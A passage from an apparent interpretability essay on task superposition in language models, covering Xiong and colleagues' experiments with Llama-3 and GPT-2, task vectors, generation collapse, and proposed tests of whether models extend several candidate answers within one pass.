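Language models can also assign probability to the answers of several tasks at once, which Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) call task superposition in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. They gave Llama-3 70B a prompt that mixed addition examples, 20 each with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish. For 91 + 83, the model gave the answer in digits a probability of 0.52 and the answers in the three languages 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11.

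Long answers are weaker evidence for parallel computation than they seem. The French answer begins with "cent", and to produce that word the model only has to compute that the sum is between 100 and 199. Once "cent" is in the text, the model can continue in French alone and compute the rest of the answer.

A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Xiong and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model to return one character from a string of eight, with examples in the prompt showing which position to use. Within each training prompt, all the examples used the same position. When they mixed equal numbers of examples for the second and sixth positions in one prompt, the model gave each of the two characters a probability of about 0.5. Each answer is a single character, so the model had to retrieve both in the same pass.

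They also looked for the mixture inside Llama-3 8B. Earlier research had found that a hidden state partway through a model, called a task vector, can encode which task the examples show. When a prompt mixed tasks, its task vector lay between those of the separate tasks. When they inserted a weighted average of two task vectors into the model, both tasks' answers appeared in its output, and changing the weights changed the answers' probabilities. However, irrelevant answers got more probability than they did with a mixed prompt.

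A mixture inserted this way therefore survives to the output, whereas Wu and colleagues found that a mixture of two words faded to one within a few layers. The results may differ because the text before a soft token usually favours one of the words, while nothing in Xiong and colleagues' new question favours either task.

The mixture doesn't last beyond the first output token. Xiong and colleagues report that the model then tends to continue with a single task, an effect they call generation collapse. The chosen token makes the task clear at every later step, so an ordinary model gains little from keeping the alternatives open.

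### Holding candidates and extending them

As with continuous thoughts, holding several candidates in a hidden state counts as search only if the next step extends each of them. A model could instead keep one as a backup or carry them all unchanged to the output, and detecting the candidates with a probe doesn't show which of these is happening.

Suppressing the stronger candidate also doesn't show whether the model was extending both candidates at once. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. It may have been preparing both endings from the start, or it may have turned to "habit" only once "rabbit" was gone. The better test is to leave "rabbit" in place, suppress "habit", and look for features that prepare only for "habit". If those features were active before the suppression and disappear after it, the model was extending both.

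Path merging comes closest to a search, because each layer builds on the sets from the previous layer. To complete the third test, an experimenter could remove one node from a stored set between two layers. In the graph with edges A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and C→E, removing C from the set for A should stop E from entering that set in the next layer, while D should still enter through B.

The random processes allow an equally precise prediction. After a single 1, the correct belief is 1/3 for $S_0$ and 2/3 for $S_R$. If an experimenter removes the $S_0$ component and the next digit is 0, a network that updates its stored belief should assign all probability to $S_0$, because $S_R$ always leads there, while one that recomputes the belief from the digits would still split its probability between $S_0$ and $S_1$.

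Testing whether task superposition can extend several reasoning paths requires tasks with at least two steps, since retrieving a character produces no intermediate result to build on. An experimenter could train a small model on "add 2, then double" and "add 6, then double", with one task per prompt, and then mix examples of both in a single prompt. For the number 10, the intermediate results are 12 and 16, and the answers are 24 and 32. If the model carries both tasks through, both answers should appear. If removing the direction for 12 from a middle layer eliminated 24 but left 32 unchanged, the model would have extended two candidates separately within one pass.
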